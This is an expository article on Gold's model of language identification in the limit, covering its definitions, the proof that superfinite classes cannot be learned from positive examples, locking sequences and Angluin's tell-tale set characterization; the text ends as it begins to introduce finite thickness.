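# Gold's Identification in the Limit and the Limits of Learning Languages from Examples

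## Gold's model: languages, examples and success in the limit

Language identification in the limit is a mathematical model of learning from examples. A teacher picks an unknown language from a known collection and presents its sentences one at a time. After each sentence, a learner guesses which language it is. The learner succeeds if, after finitely many wrong guesses, it settles permanently on the right language. E. Mark Gold described the model in a 1964 memorandum for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and then in a May 1967 paper in the journal *Information and Control*. The paper is best known for showing that no learner can identify every language in even some quite simple collections if it sees only correct sentences and is never told which sentences are incorrect.

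That condition came from thinking about children. Shafer (2021), in *Language Identification in the Limit*, notes that a child may well hear "don't tickle me" but will hardly ever hear "don't giggle me" with a warning that it is not English. How anyone learns a grammar from such one-sided material was already an open question in the 1950s. Levelt (1975) traces the work from a 1957 paper by the psychologist George Miller and the linguist Noam Chomsky, through the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, to Gold. When Levelt reviewed the field in 1972, Gold's was the only published paper that tried systematically to prove which classes of languages a learner can acquire from which kinds of data. Gold's aim was more abstract than a theory of how children learn. Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles (2007), in *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data*, quote Gold's wish to "construct a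 precise model for the intuitive notion 'able to speak a language'" and so to study in theory how a machine might gain that ability.

### A guessing game

Shafer introduces the model with a number game. A teacher thinks of a set of whole numbers and reveals its members one by one. The first number is 6, and the learner guesses that the set contains only 6. The second is 18, so the learner changes its guess to the multiples of 6. The next number, 60, fits that guess, but 14 does not, so the learner changes its guess to the even numbers. The next number, 1002, is also even, so the learner keeps that guess.

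The teacher never comments on the guesses. If the set is the even numbers, the learner's guess is already correct and no later number can conflict with it, but the learner cannot know this. If the set is the even numbers plus 7, the guess is wrong, and the 7 may not appear for another million steps. Shafer compares the learner to a scientist, whose observations can refute a hypothesis but never establish that it is correct.

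Now suppose the teacher had only those five numbers in mind, 6, 14, 18, 60 and 1002, and repeats them forever. The guess "even numbers" is then wrong, but no example will ever contradict it, since every number that arrives is even. The learner has overgeneralized, meaning it has guessed a set that properly contains the true one. If a guess is too small, a missing member eventually appears and exposes the error, but positive examples never show that a guess is too large.

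### The definitions

Gold's model starts with a finite alphabet of symbols, which may be letters, speech sounds or whole English words. A string is a finite sequence of these symbols, and a language is any set of strings. The model includes nothing else about a language, such as what its sentences mean or how people use them. Johnson (2004), in *Gold’s Theorem and Cognitive Science*, reports that Gold thought such languages "too simple to do anything with". Johnson thinks this understates what they can represent, since the symbols could also encode a sentence's grammatical structure, its meaning, or the situation in which somebody utters it. The central theorem does not require strings either. A language can be a set of any items that a learner can tell apart, such as numbers.

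A class of languages is the collection of candidates, and the target language is the member of the class from which the examples come. Gold considered two ways of presenting the target language. A text is an infinite sequence of strings from the language in which every string of the language appears at least once. The strings can appear in any order and can repeat. For example, 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on is a text for the even numbers, and a sequence that begins 4, 2, 2, 2, 8 can be another. A text for a finite language must repeat strings because the sequence is infinite. An informant lists all possible strings and labels each one as in the language or not. A learner given an informant for the even numbers would eventually find out that 7 is not in the set, while a learner given a text would only see that 7 has not appeared yet.

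The steps in the sequence show the order of the examples, not how much time passes between them. Johnson notes that a child might receive example 90 less than a second after example 89, but take a nap between examples 92 and 93.

A learner is any function that takes the finite list of examples so far and returns a guess at the language. Since nobody can write out an infinite language, the guess has to be a finite name for it, such as a grammar or a program. Gold allowed two kinds of name. A tester is a program that decides whether any given string belongs to the language, and a generator is a program that lists the language's strings. Anyone with a tester can build a generator by running through all strings and printing the ones that pass, but the reverse is not always possible, because a string that has not yet been listed may still appear later.

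Heinz (2010) points out in *Computational Theories of Learning and Developmental Psycholinguistics* that this notion of a learner is broad enough to cover neural networks and Bayesian statistical models as well as systems of explicit rules, since each takes in a finite body of experience and produces a grammar. Gold required the learner to be computable, meaning that a program could carry it out. Johnson drops this requirement when proving the central negative result, which strengthens the result by ruling out more learners.

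Success has the following definition. A learner φ identifies a class C in the limit from text if, for every language L in C and every text t₁, t₂, t₃, … for L, there is some step n from which point on the learner always guesses L. The class is identifiable if at least one such learner exists. In symbols:

∃ φ  ∀ L in C  ∀ text t for L  ∃ n  ∀ m ≥ n :  φ(t₁, …, tₘ) = L

If a language has several names, the learner must also settle on one. In the abstract of the 1967 paper, reproduced in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, Gold requires that, from some point on, the learner's guess is correct and no longer changes. The definition for an informant is the same, except that the learner receives labelled examples instead of a text.

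The order of the quantifiers in that line is crucial. The learner comes first, so a single function must work for every language in the class. The text comes before the step n, so the learner must succeed on every text, including one composed by someone who knows exactly how it will react to each example, but n can depend on the text and can be arbitrarily large. If the target is {6, 18} and the text opens with a million 6s, the learner may be wrong for a million steps and still count as successful. Johnson notes that for some identifiable classes, every successful learner has some language for which no fixed number of steps is enough for every text.

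### Why no single language is unlearnable

The problem becomes trivial if the quantifiers over learners and languages are swapped, so that each language may have its own learner. For any language L, a function that ignores its input and always guesses L is right from the first step on every text for L. Heinz observes that in this sense somebody could "solve" the learning of English today with the function that maps all experience to the correct grammar of English. That function exists even though linguists have not finished writing the grammar, but it is useless. The sensible question is whether one procedure can learn English and also Spanish, Arabic and Inuktitut, depending on which it hears.

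Learnability is therefore a property of classes of languages, though people have mistakenly treated it as a property of individual languages. Johnson gives the example of *Rethinking Innateness*, a 1996 book by the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman and colleagues, which presents relative clauses as the kind of structure that might make a language unlearnable according to Gold. That claim has no meaning under Gold's definitions. However complex a language is, the class containing only that language is trivially learnable.

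A class of languages can be learnable even if it is infinite. Johnson points to an infinite class in which no two languages share a string, so the first example identifies the language. Difficulties arise when languages overlap, especially when one contains another.

### Learning every finite language

The class of all finite languages is a first example that requires some learning. It contains infinitely many languages, with no upper bound on their size. A very simple learner succeeds on this class by guessing, at every step, the language consisting of exactly the strings seen so far.

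To see that this works, suppose the target L has k strings. A text contains every string of L, so each string has a first position at which it appears. Let N be the largest of these k positions, which is finite because k is finite. By step N the learner has seen every string of L, and it never sees any others because a text contains only strings of L. Its guess is therefore L from step N onwards. Its first guess contains one string, and it adds each of the others when they first appear, so it changes its guess exactly k − 1 times, whatever the text.

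The learner cannot tell when step N has passed. Suppose it has seen 6, 18, 6, 6, 18 and then nothing but 6s and 18s for a year. The target may be {6, 18}, or it may be {6, 18, 60} with 60 yet to appear. No learner could rule out the larger language, because any finite run of examples from the smaller language can also begin a text for the larger one. Lange and colleagues put the general point in terms of computability theory. Whether a learner has reached its final hypothesis is in general undecidable, which means that no program can always give the answer.

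This learner arguably only keeps a record of its examples, but other identifiable classes require generalization. In an example from Shafer, each language consists of all the positive whole numbers except one, and the learner has to find the missing number. It guesses the smallest number that has not yet appeared. If the missing number is 40, then 1 to 39 will all have appeared after finitely many examples, and from then on the learner will always guess 40. It will have correctly identified an infinite language after seeing only a finite part of it.

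### Two stricter criteria

Gold compared identification in the limit with two stricter standards. Under finite identification, the learner must at some point correctly announce that its guess is right. Under fixed-time identification, its guess must be right by a step chosen before any of the text is seen.

Classes of just two languages are enough to separate the three standards. If the candidates are the even numbers and the odd numbers, the first example identifies the language, so the learner meets even the strictest standard, with a deadline of one step. If the candidates are the multiples of 2 and the multiples of 3, no fixed deadline works. A text for either language may begin with any finite number of multiples of 6, which belong to both, so the learner may have seen nothing else by the deadline. Its guess at that point names at most one of the two languages, and the teacher can continue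 with the other. Johnson gives this argument for any two languages that share a string, so hardly any interesting class can be learned by a fixed deadline. With the multiples of 2 and 3, the learner can still announce the answer eventually, because every text for the multiples of 2 must at some point contain a number that is not a multiple of 3, such as 2 or 4, and every text for the multiples of 3 must contain one that is not a multiple of 2.

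Finally, let the candidates be the multiples of 2 and the multiples of 6. An example such as 14 would prove that the target is the larger set. But if the target is the smaller set, every example fits both candidates, so the learner can never safely announce an answer. The learner can still identify the target in the limit by guessing the multiples of 6 and switching to the multiples of 2 if any other number appears. The class of finite languages is also identifiable in the limit but not under either stricter standard.

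Gold's criterion is lenient about time and certainty, so negative results under it are stronger than positive ones. A proof that a class is identifiable in the limit doesn't guarantee that learning will finish within a lifetime, or that anyone will be able to tell when it has. But if no learner can identify a class in the limit, none can learn it under stricter standards either.

### Identification by enumeration

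For his positive results, Gold used identification by enumeration, a method that works for many classes of languages. The learner has a list of the languages in the class, L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on. At each step, it guesses the first language on the list that agrees with all the examples so far.

The method always succeeds with an informant. Suppose the target first appears at position j in the list. Each of the j − 1 languages before it differs from the target on at least one string. The informant will eventually label that string, which permanently rules out the wrong language. After finitely many steps, the learner has eliminated all the earlier candidates and reached position j, where it stays because the target agrees with every correct label. To carry this out, a program must be able to produce the list and decide whether any given string belongs to any given language on it.

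With a text, the method may fail, depending on the order of the list. If the even numbers come first and the multiples of 6 second, a learner whose target is the multiples of 6 guesses the even numbers at the first step and never sees an example that rules them out. This is the same overgeneralization as in the guessing game, and putting the smaller set first avoids it. Ordering the list also works for the class of all finite languages. If all possible strings are numbered, each finite set can be given a code, the sum of 2ⁱ over the numbers i of its strings. A set always has a higher code than any of its proper subsets, so if the list is in order of the codes, the first set that contains all the examples is exactly the set of strings seen so far. The record-keeping learner is therefore an enumerating learner that uses this list. For some classes, though, no order works, and Gold's negative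 result concerns those classes.

Gold used enumeration only to show that a successful learner exists, but it has caused some confusion about what he was proposing. Johnson discusses critics, among them the philosopher Fiona Cowie, who objected that children do not test every logically possible grammar against what they hear. Gold's enumerating learner does not do this either. It stops at the first candidate that fits what it has heard, and in an infinite class a learner that had to test every candidate would never settle on one. Johnson suspects that the critics mistook a device from Gold's positive proofs for a description of all the learners that the negative theorem covers. Enumeration would be a poor model of a child in any case, since a learner whose target is at position one billion must first eliminate all the languages ahead of it.

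### What a text and an informant allow

Gold measured the two kinds of presentation against a series of standard classes, most of which come from Chomsky's classification of grammars. They grow from one to the next:

- The regular languages are those that a machine with a fixed, finite number of internal states can recognize, such as the strings made by repeating *ab* any number of times.
- The context-free languages have grammars whose rules replace a single symbol whatever stands around it. One of them consists of any number of *a*s followed by equally many *b*s, and Heinz's survey puts the nesting of English clauses inside one another at this level.
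- The context-sensitive languages have grammars whose rules may also depend on the neighbouring symbols, which allows equal numbers of *a*s, *b*s and *c*s in succession.
- The primitive recursive languages are those for which a program can decide membership using only loops whose number of repetitions is settled before the loop starts, so that the program is certain to halt.

The classes of recursive and recursively enumerable languages are larger still. A language is recursive if some program always halts with the right answer about whether a string belongs to it, and recursively enumerable if some program can list its members. At the other end, just above the class of finite languages, Gold placed what he called a superfinite class, which contains every finite language and at least one infinite language. Johnson sets out the results for computable learners as follows.

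| Class of languages | Identifiable from text? | Identifiable from an informant? |
|---|---|---|
| All finite languages | Yes | Yes |
| All finite languages and one infinite regular language | No | Yes |
| Regular | No | Yes |
| Context-free | No | Yes |
| Context-sensitive | No | Yes |
| Primitive recursive | No | Yes |
| Recursive | No | No |
| Recursively enumerable | No | No |

The text column has one exception. When a primitive recursive rule generates the text and the learner may answer with a generator, the learner can identify even the recursively enumerable languages.

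The two columns change from yes to no for different reasons. With an informant, the obstacle is computational. A program can list testers for all the primitive recursive languages, so a learner can identify them by enumeration. No program can list testers for all the recursive languages without also listing some programs that never halt, and Gold proved that no other computable method can identify the whole class either. A learner that didn't have to be computable could still identify them by enumeration, because a list of the recursive languages exists even though no program can produce it.

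With a text, the limit comes far earlier. The regular languages are the simplest of Chomsky's infinite families, and programmers describe them every day with short search patterns, but no function, computable or not, can identify them all from positive examples. Even a less rich class can be impossible to learn. The record-keeping learner identifies all the finite languages, but if a single infinite language is added to them, no learner can identify the whole class.

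## Why positive examples cannot identify a superfinite class

Gold proved this result as Theorem I.8 of the 1967 paper. In Johnson's version, the theorem states that no computable learner can identify a superfinite class in the limit, even if the text is recursive, meaning that some program could produce it, and the learner may answer with a generator. Both conditions help the learner, because it has fewer texts to handle and generators are the easier kind of name. The result therefore also holds for arbitrary texts and for testers. Theorem I.9 shows that learners answering with testers fail even when a primitive recursive rule generates the text.

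Gold's proof relied on earlier theorems in the paper, but simpler proofs now exist. One describes a teacher who tries to defeat the learner, and another uses a lemma that Lenore Blum and Manuel Blum published in 1975. Neither proof requires the learner to be computable.

### A teacher who waits for the learner

In one simple class of languages, L₁ contains only the string *a*, L₂ contains *a* and *aa*, L₃ contains *a*, *aa* and *aaa*, and so on. The class also includes L∞, which contains every string of one or more *a*s. This class is much smaller than a superfinite class, since it has only one finite language of each size, but no learner can identify even this class from positive examples.

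Let φ be any learner. The teacher repeats *a* until φ guesses L₁. If φ never does, the teacher repeats *a* forever, and φ fails on L₁ because the sequence *a*, *a*, *a*, … is a text for L₁. If φ does guess L₁, the teacher switches to *aa* and repeats it until φ guesses L₂. If φ never does, it fails on L₂, because the whole sequence contains only *a* and *aa* and is a text for L₂. If φ does guess L₂, the teacher switches to *aaa* and repeats it until φ guesses L₃, and so on.

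If the stage for Lₙ never ends, the teacher has produced a text for Lₙ on which φ does not settle on Lₙ. If every stage ends, the teacher presents every string of *a*s and nothing else, so the whole sequence is a text for L∞. On that text φ guesses L₁, later L₂, later L₃, and so on, so it changes its guess infinitely often and does not identify L∞. In both cases, φ fails to learn some language in the class.

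The text that defeats φ depends on how φ behaves, and a different learner may succeed on it. Johnson points out that the teacher, who seems to need access to the learner's thoughts, is just a vivid way of specifying the text. The proof requires only that the text exists. If the learner is computable, a program can construct the text, at least if each language in the class has a single name. The program plays the teacher by running the learner on the examples so far and checking its guess.

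### A sensible learner that fails

The teacher can defeat a learner that looks well designed for this class. This learner guesses L∞ if the longest string so far first appeared within the last three examples, which suggests that the strings are still getting longer. Otherwise it concludes that they have stopped growing and guesses the finite language that ends with the longest string it has seen.

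The rule works on every finite language in the class. If the target is L₃, then *aaa* eventually appears and nothing longer follows, so the learner settles on L₃ at most three steps later. The rule also works on L∞ if the strings arrive in order of length, because each example is then the longest yet and the learner guesses L∞ at every step. Against the waiting teacher, however, it behaves as follows.

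| Steps | Example, repeated | Guess at the first three of these steps | Guess at the fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | *a* | L∞ | L₁ |
| 5–8 | *aa* | L∞ | L₂ |
| 9–12 | *aaa* | L∞ | L₃ |
| 13–16 | *aaaa* | L∞ | L₄ |

The pattern continues forever. The learner guesses the target, L∞, three times out of four, but every fourth guess is wrong, so the learner never settles on L∞.

Waiting longer does not help the learner. If it waits for 1,000 repetitions before it retreats to a finite language, the teacher supplies 1,000 repetitions. If it doubles the wait after every mistake, the stages double in length, but each still ends. The learner could also decide at some point to stay with L∞ permanently. The teacher, who is then waiting for a guess such as L₄, keeps repeating *aaaa* forever, so the text is a text for L₄ and the learner's guess stays wrong. Any rule that treats the absence of longer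 strings as evidence must either keep retreating to a finite language after enough repetition, and so fail on L∞, or eventually stop retreating, and so fail on some finite language.

### Which errors a text exposes

A text eventually refutes any guess that lacks some string of the target. As in the guessing game, the only wrong guesses it never refutes are those that contain the whole target plus extra strings. In the example with strings of *a*s, if the learner guesses L₃ and the target is larger, the next longer string will eventually appear and refute the guess. But if the target is L₃ and the learner guesses L∞, no string in the text refutes the guess.

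The natural way to avoid guessing too large a language is to start small and move to a larger one only when an example requires it. A learner can tell the multiples of 6 from the multiples of 2 this way, and *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) notes that every finite collection of languages is identifiable. For such a collection, the learner can list the languages so that each comes after any smaller one it contains, then guess the first that includes every example so far. Every language listed before the target lacks some string of the target, and is ruled out when the text eventually presents that string.

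The languages L₁, L₂, L₃, … and L∞ cannot be listed so that each comes before every language that contains it. L∞ contains all the others, so it would have to come after infinitely many languages, which no position on a list allows. If L∞ is at position one million, some finite languages come later, and an enumerating learner will guess L∞ for each of those and never move on. A learner that always guesses the smallest language consistent with the examples fails on L∞ instead, because new examples keep forcing it to enlarge its guess. An informant removes the difficulty, because a negative label can refute L∞.

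### Locking sequences

The waiting teacher argument shows that a learner that identifies all the finite languages must fail on the infinite one. The Blums' lemma gives another proof of the same theorem. Given any learner that identifies the infinite language, the lemma can be used to find a finite language on which that learner fails.

A locking sequence for a learner φ on a language L is a finite sequence σ of strings from L after which φ guesses L and keeps guessing L, whatever further strings from L it receives. In symbols, φ(στ) = L for every finite, possibly empty, sequence τ of strings from L, where στ means σ followed by τ. If a learner identifies L from every text for L, then it has a locking sequence on L. *Learning Languages with Decidable Hypotheses* (2020) credits this lemma to the Blums.

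Shafer gives a proof by contradiction. Suppose φ identifies L but has no locking sequence on it. Then after any finite sequence σ of strings from L, some further strings from L will make φ change its guess. If none did, φ would keep the guess φ(σ) forever on the sequence formed by putting σ in front of any text for L. That sequence is still a text for L, and φ identifies L, so the guess must be L. This would make σ a locking sequence, contradicting the assumption.

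Now let w₁, w₂, w₃, … be any text for L. We build a new sequence by starting with w₁, adding strings from L that make φ change its guess, then adding w₂ and more strings that make φ change its guess, and so on. The new sequence includes all the w's and only strings from L, so it is also a text for L. But φ changes its guess infinitely often on it, so φ does not identify L. This contradiction proves the lemma.

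Gold's theorem follows from the lemma by contradiction. Suppose φ identifies a superfinite class, and let L be an infinite language in the class. By the lemma, φ has a locking sequence σ on L. We can assume σ is nonempty, because appending a string of L to a locking sequence gives another locking sequence. Let F be the set of strings in σ. F is finite, so it belongs to the class and differs from L. The sequence that starts with σ and then repeats σ's first string forever is a text for F. Every string in it also belongs to L, so φ guesses L from the end of σ onwards. φ therefore fails to identify F, which contradicts the assumption that it identifies the class.

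For the strings of *a*s, the locking sequence might be *a*, *aaa*, *aa*. If those three examples lock a learner onto L∞, it will still guess L∞ after a million more repetitions of *aa*, even if the target is L₃.

The lemma guarantees only that some locking sequence exists. *A Map of Update Constraints in Inductive Inference* (2014) points out that a learner can succeed on a text even though no initial part of that text is a locking sequence. For example, a learner might always guess L∞, except that it guesses L₁ at the first step where the text departs from the order *a*, *aa*, *aaa*, …. It makes at most one mistake on any text for L∞, so it identifies L∞. The sequence *a*, *a*, *a* is a locking sequence because the departure has already happened. But if a text follows the order exactly, no initial part of it is a locking sequence, because a departure could still come next. This does not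 affect the derivation of Gold's theorem, where we choose the text and can begin it with a locking sequence.

The lemma also holds under weaker standards of success. *Learning Languages with Decidable Hypotheses* gives a version for learners that may keep changing their name for the language forever, provided that every name is correct from some point on. For such a learner, some finite sequence guarantees that all later guesses are correct, and the same short proof shows that the learner cannot identify a superfinite class. Alves (2021), in *Language learnability in the limit for general metrics*, states a version, credited to Partha Niyogi, for learners that only need to come close to the target. For every distance ε greater than zero, there is a finite set of data after which the learner's guesses stay within ε of the language. Whether this weaker requirement makes learning easier depends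 on how one measures the distance between languages.

### The growing chain

Neither proof depends on the strings being *a*s, or even on most of the languages being finite. Both need only the following structure:

L₁ ⊂ L₂ ⊂ L₃ ⊂ …  and  L∞ = L₁ ∪ L₂ ∪ L₃ ∪ …

The chain is infinite, and each language in it properly contains the one before. The class also includes the union of the chain, which is the language containing exactly the strings that appear in at least one of the chain's languages. Johnson says a class with this structure has the "Gold Property". Bonato (2006), in *A Study on Learnability for Rigid Lambek Grammars*, calls the union a limit point of the class.

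The locking argument shows that no learner can identify such a class. If φ identifies L∞, it has a locking sequence σ on L∞. Since σ contains only finitely many strings, some language Lₙ in the chain contains them all, and σ followed by a text for Lₙ is itself a text for Lₙ. But every string in this text also belongs to L∞, so φ keeps guessing L∞ after σ and fails to identify Lₙ.

Every superfinite class contains a growing chain and its union. Take an infinite language L in the class and number its strings w₁, w₂, w₃, and so on. The sets {w₁}, {w₁, w₂}, {w₁, w₂, w₃}, … are finite, so they belong to the class. Each properly contains the one before, and their union is L.

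A class can have this structure without containing any finite language. Let Lₙ be the set of strings with at most n *a*s followed by one or more *b*s. Every Lₙ is infinite, and each is strictly contained in the next, which allows one more *a*. Their union is the set of strings with any number of *a*s followed by one or more *b*s. No learner can identify the class containing every Lₙ and this union, so excluding finite languages is not enough to make a class identifiable. *Language Generation in the Limit* excludes them for a different reason, and the classes of regular and context-free languages remain unidentifiable under that restriction.

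On the other hand, a class can be unidentifiable without containing an endless chain. The sets that contain every positive whole number except one form an identifiable class, as the game with the missing number showed. Shafer asks, as an exercise, what happens when the set of all positive whole numbers is added to this class. The enlarged class is unidentifiable, even though none of the sets with a missing number contains another and so no chain is longer than two. A learner that identifies the full set has a locking sequence on it, and some number, say 40, does not occur in that sequence. If the learner is given the sequence and then all the numbers except 40, it will guess the full set forever, when the correct guess is the set without 40.

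The teacher can defeat a learner on this class by switching between the full set and sets missing one number. The teacher lists the numbers in order until the learner guesses the full set, then withholds the next number, say 40, and lists others until the learner guesses that 40 is missing. The teacher then presents 40 and goes back to listing the numbers in order. If the learner ever fails to make the next expected guess, the teacher never switches again, and the learner has failed on the current set. If the learner always makes the expected guess, every number eventually appears, and the learner is wrong infinitely often about the full set. *Language Identification with Succinct Machine-Independent Traces* (2026) uses this kind of switching, between a language and smaller ones inside it, to prove limits on learners that receive extra information with each string. The growing chain is thus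 sufficient for failure but not necessary. Angluin found the exact condition in 1980, and it concerns finite sets of examples that rule out smaller languages.

The argument with the chain relies on the learner making one guess at a time. A learner that may make two guesses at each step, and succeeds if one of them is right from some point on, can identify L₁, L₂, L₃, … together with L∞. It always guesses L∞ and the finite language that ends with the longest string so far. However, *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025) gives a simple countable collection that no learner can identify with any fixed number of guesses, k. In the proof, the teacher keeps a chain of up to k + 1 candidate languages. When the chain is full, the learner's list must omit at least one of them, and the teacher can return to a language that is missing. Over the whole sequence, the teacher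 presents every string of some language that the learner's list omits infinitely often.

### Regular and context-free languages

The theorem applies to classes that linguists and computer scientists study, including the regular languages. Every finite language is regular, because a finite-state machine can recognize it by using a separate state for each prefix of its strings. The set of all strings of *a*s is an infinite regular language. The class of regular languages is therefore superfinite, so no learner can identify it from text.

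Context-free grammars can also describe every finite language. Bonato gives a grammar with one rule for each string, which replaces the starting symbol with that string. Context-free grammars can describe the strings of *a*s too, so the class of context-free languages is superfinite and cannot be identified from text. Any larger class that contains them cannot be identified either, because a learner that identifies a class also identifies every part of it.

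Lange and colleagues write that this result may seem disappointing because many applications use regular and context-free languages, and that Gold's examples may at first have discouraged people from studying learning in the limit. The result does not rule out learners that identify some of the regular languages. A class of regular languages cannot be identified from positive examples if it includes an infinite growing chain of languages and the union of that chain, but some useful classes do not include both.

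### What the proofs leave open to the learner

The proofs place no limits on the function φ, so they apply even to a learner with unlimited computing power. The teacher's strategy still works if the learner can answer questions that no program can answer, such as whether an arbitrary program will halt. The learner can also remember every example. It has no deadline, and the teacher will wait any finite number of steps before moving on.

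The difficulty doesn't depend on the languages being complicated either, since L∞ and every language in the chain of *a*s are very simple. Johnson stresses that only the relations between the languages matter. Encoding structure, meaning or context in the strings can distinguish languages that would otherwise share the same strings, but if the enriched languages still form a growing chain with its union in the class, no learner can identify them all.

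The theorem also applies to learners with preferences, because a preference is part of the function φ and the proofs hold for every φ. A learner may favour simple grammars, assume that certain rules hold until there is strong evidence against them, or give up a large language if none of its extra sentences appear in the next 1,000 examples. Johnson includes strategies of the last two kinds among those the theorem covers, though some psychologists and philosophers have taken it to apply only to learners without biases. A preference can affect which languages in the class the learner fails on. For example, a learner that never guesses L∞ can identify all the finite languages, while one that always guesses L∞ identifies only that language.

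## Tell-tale sets: which classes can be identified

A learner fails for good if it settles on a language that is too large, because no positive example can correct it. In 1980 the computer scientist Dana Angluin found the exact condition under which a learner can avoid this error. Every language in the class must contain a finite set of strings, which she called a tell-tale. Once the learner has seen a language's tell-tale, it can safely guess that language, because no proper subset of it in the class contains all those strings.

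In symbols, a finite set T is a tell-tale set for a language L in a class C if

T ⊆ L, and no L′ in C satisfies T ⊆ L′ ⊊ L.

"Smaller" here means properly contained in L. If the class consists of the multiples of 2 and the multiples of 6, then {14} is a tell-tale set for the multiples of 2, because 14 is not a multiple of 6. The class has no language smaller than the multiples of 6, so any finite subset of them, such as {6}, is a tell-tale set. In the class of all finite languages, each language is its own tell-tale set. But in the class of L₁, L₂, L₃, … and L∞, the language L∞ has no tell-tale set, because any finite set of strings of *a*s is contained in Lₙ, where n is the length of its longest string.

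A tell-tale set can fit more than one language. For example, {6} fits both candidates, because 6 is also a multiple of 2. The set only has to rule out proper subsets of its own language, because any other wrong guess lacks a string of the target, and the learner can reject it when that string appears in the text.

Angluin's theorem has one version for unrestricted learners and another for computable ones. For an unrestricted learner, a class is identifiable from text if and only if its languages can be listed as L₁, L₂, L₃, … and each has a tell-tale set. The languages of any identifiable class can be listed because each one is the learner's guess on some finite sequence of strings, and those sequences can themselves be listed.

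### A learner that waits for the tell-tale set

Suppose each language Lₖ on the list has a tell-tale set Tₖ, and let S be the set of examples so far. The learner guesses the first language on the list for which

Tₖ ⊆ S ⊆ Lₖ.

The learner guesses a language that contains every example so far and whose tell-tale strings have all appeared. If no language qualifies, it guesses L₁.

To see that this works, suppose the target first appears at position j. The target contains every example, and its tell-tale set is finite, so Lⱼ qualifies from some step onwards. If an earlier language Lₖ lacks some string of the target, that string eventually appears and permanently disqualifies Lₖ. Otherwise, Lₖ properly contains the target. The target then cannot contain all of Tₖ, because the definition of a tell-tale set rules out a smaller language in the class that contains Tₖ. So some string of Tₖ never appears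 in the text, and Lₖ never qualifies. Only finitely many languages come before position j, so the learner settles on Lⱼ after finitely many steps.

Waiting for the tell-tale set fixes the fault in identification by enumeration, so the even numbers can now safely come before the multiples of 6 on the list. With {14} as the tell-tale set for the even numbers, the learner does not guess them until 14 appears, which never happens if the target is the multiples of 6. The wait can delay the correct guess. If the target is the even numbers and the text begins 6, 2, the 2 rules out the multiples of 6, but the learner still cannot guess the even numbers until 14 appears.

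A single example can change this learner's guess, which is a drawback if the examples are private data. *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (Mehrotra, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies learners whose output probabilities must barely change when one example is replaced. No such learner can identify, from every text, even the class made up of just two languages, the multiples of 2 and the multiples of 6. If the examples are drawn at random instead, private learners can identify exactly the classes that satisfy Angluin's condition. The private learner in that proof scores each candidate language and deducts points while the language's tell-tale set has not appeared.

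### Extracting a tell-tale set from a successful learner

For the other half of the theorem, suppose a learner φ identifies the class, and let L be any language in the class. By the Blums' lemma, φ has a locking sequence σ on L. Let T be the set of strings in σ.

If the class had a language L′ that contained T and was a proper subset of L, then a text for L′ could begin with σ, and φ would keep guessing L on that text, as it did with the growing chain. But φ identifies every language in the class, so no such L′ exists, and T is a tell-tale set for L.

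Sato's *Inductive Inference of Formal Languages* (1995) states that a language L in a class has no tell-tale set exactly when there are growing finite sets T₁ ⊂ T₂ ⊂ T₃ ⊂ … whose union is L, and for each Tₙ the class has a language that contains Tₙ and is a proper subset of L. These smaller languages need not contain one another, as they do in the growing chain, so the condition also covers classes without an endless chain.

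### Every number except one

The sets that contain every positive whole number except one are such a case. None of them contains another, so there are no smaller languages to exclude, and any single member of a set can serve as its tell-tale set. If the sets are ordered by their missing number, Angluin's learner ends up guessing the smallest number that has not appeared, which is the strategy that worked in the missing-number game.

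As the locking argument showed, adding the set of all positive whole numbers makes the class unidentifiable. This is because the full set has no tell-tale set. Every finite part of it also lies in a smaller language in the class, as {1, 2, …, 39} lies in the set of all numbers except 40. The other languages keep their tell-tale sets.

A language can lack a tell-tale set only if its class contains infinitely many smaller languages. If there are finitely many, taking one string from the language that each of them lacks gives a tell-tale set. For example, if the class contained only the full set and the sets that lack one of the numbers from 1 to 100, then {1, 2, …, 100} would be a tell-tale set for the full set. A language with infinitely many smaller languages in its class can still have a tell-tale set. If the class consists of the multiples of k for every positive whole number k, then {1}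 is a tell-tale set for the set of all positive whole numbers, because no smaller language in the class contains 1.

### What a computable learner needs

A computable learner has to find the tell-tale sets as well as use them. Angluin's theorem for this case covers classes whose languages can be listed as L₁, L₂, … so that a program can decide, for any string and any i, whether the string belongs to Lᵢ. The regular languages and the context-free languages are two such classes. A computable learner can identify such a class if and only if some program, given i, prints the strings of a tell-tale set for Lᵢ. The program does not have to signal when the set is complete.

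The learner cannot tell whether it has a whole tell-tale set, so it uses the strings printed so far. At step n, it runs the printing program for n steps on each of the first n languages, and it waits only for the strings printed for a language to appear in the examples before guessing that language. It may therefore guess too early, before the program prints a string that would have delayed the guess. But each tell-tale set is finite, so the program prints all of it after finitely many steps. Eventually the learner has the complete sets for all the languages listed before the target, and the earlier proof applies.

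For the converse, Shafer describes a program that extracts a tell-tale set for L from a computable learner. The program builds a sequence of strings from L. At each stage it searches through all finite sequences of strings from L for a continuation that changes the learner's guess. When it finds one, it prints those strings and adds them to the sequence, then prints and adds the next string from a fixed list of L. If the search succeeded infinitely often, the sequence would be a text for L on which the learner never settles. So at some stage the search never ends. The sequence at that stage is a locking sequence, and the printed strings are a tell-tale set, although an observer can't know that the program has printed its last string.

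A class can have tell-tale sets and still have no computable learner. Lange and colleagues define a class that separates the two versions of the theorem. For each program k in a numbered list of all computer programs, the class contains an infinite language Bₖ, whose strings are k *a*s followed by any number of *b*s. It also contains a finite language Fₘ for each number m such that program k halts on every input below m. Fₘ contains the strings of Bₖ with at most m *b*s. If program k also halts on input m, Fₘ contains one more string, from outside Bₖ, which records how long the program ran.

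Fₘ is therefore smaller than Bₖ only when m is the first input on which program k runs forever. There is at most one such m, so at most one language in the class is smaller than Bₖ, and Bₖ must have a tell-tale set. For example, if the program first fails to halt on input 7, the tell-tale set needs only the string with eight *b*s.

However, no program can print these tell-tale sets. Suppose one could, and suppose someone could get a correct answer to any question of the form "does this program halt on this input?" That person could ask whether the printing for Bₖ had finished, and then find the largest number N of *b*s in any printed string. If program k fails to halt on some input, the first such input must be below N, because otherwise the corresponding Fₘ would contain the whole tell-tale set. The person could therefore determine whether program k halts on every input by asking only about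 the inputs below N. But computability theory proves that answers to halting questions are not enough to settle this in general. So no computable learner identifies the class, although an unrestricted learner does.

### Finite thickness and finite elasticity

Finding a tell-tale set for every language in a class can be laborious, but two simpler properties guarantee that the sets exist and that a computable learner can use them. Angluin introduced the first, finite thickness, which a class has if every string belongs to only finitely many of its languages.

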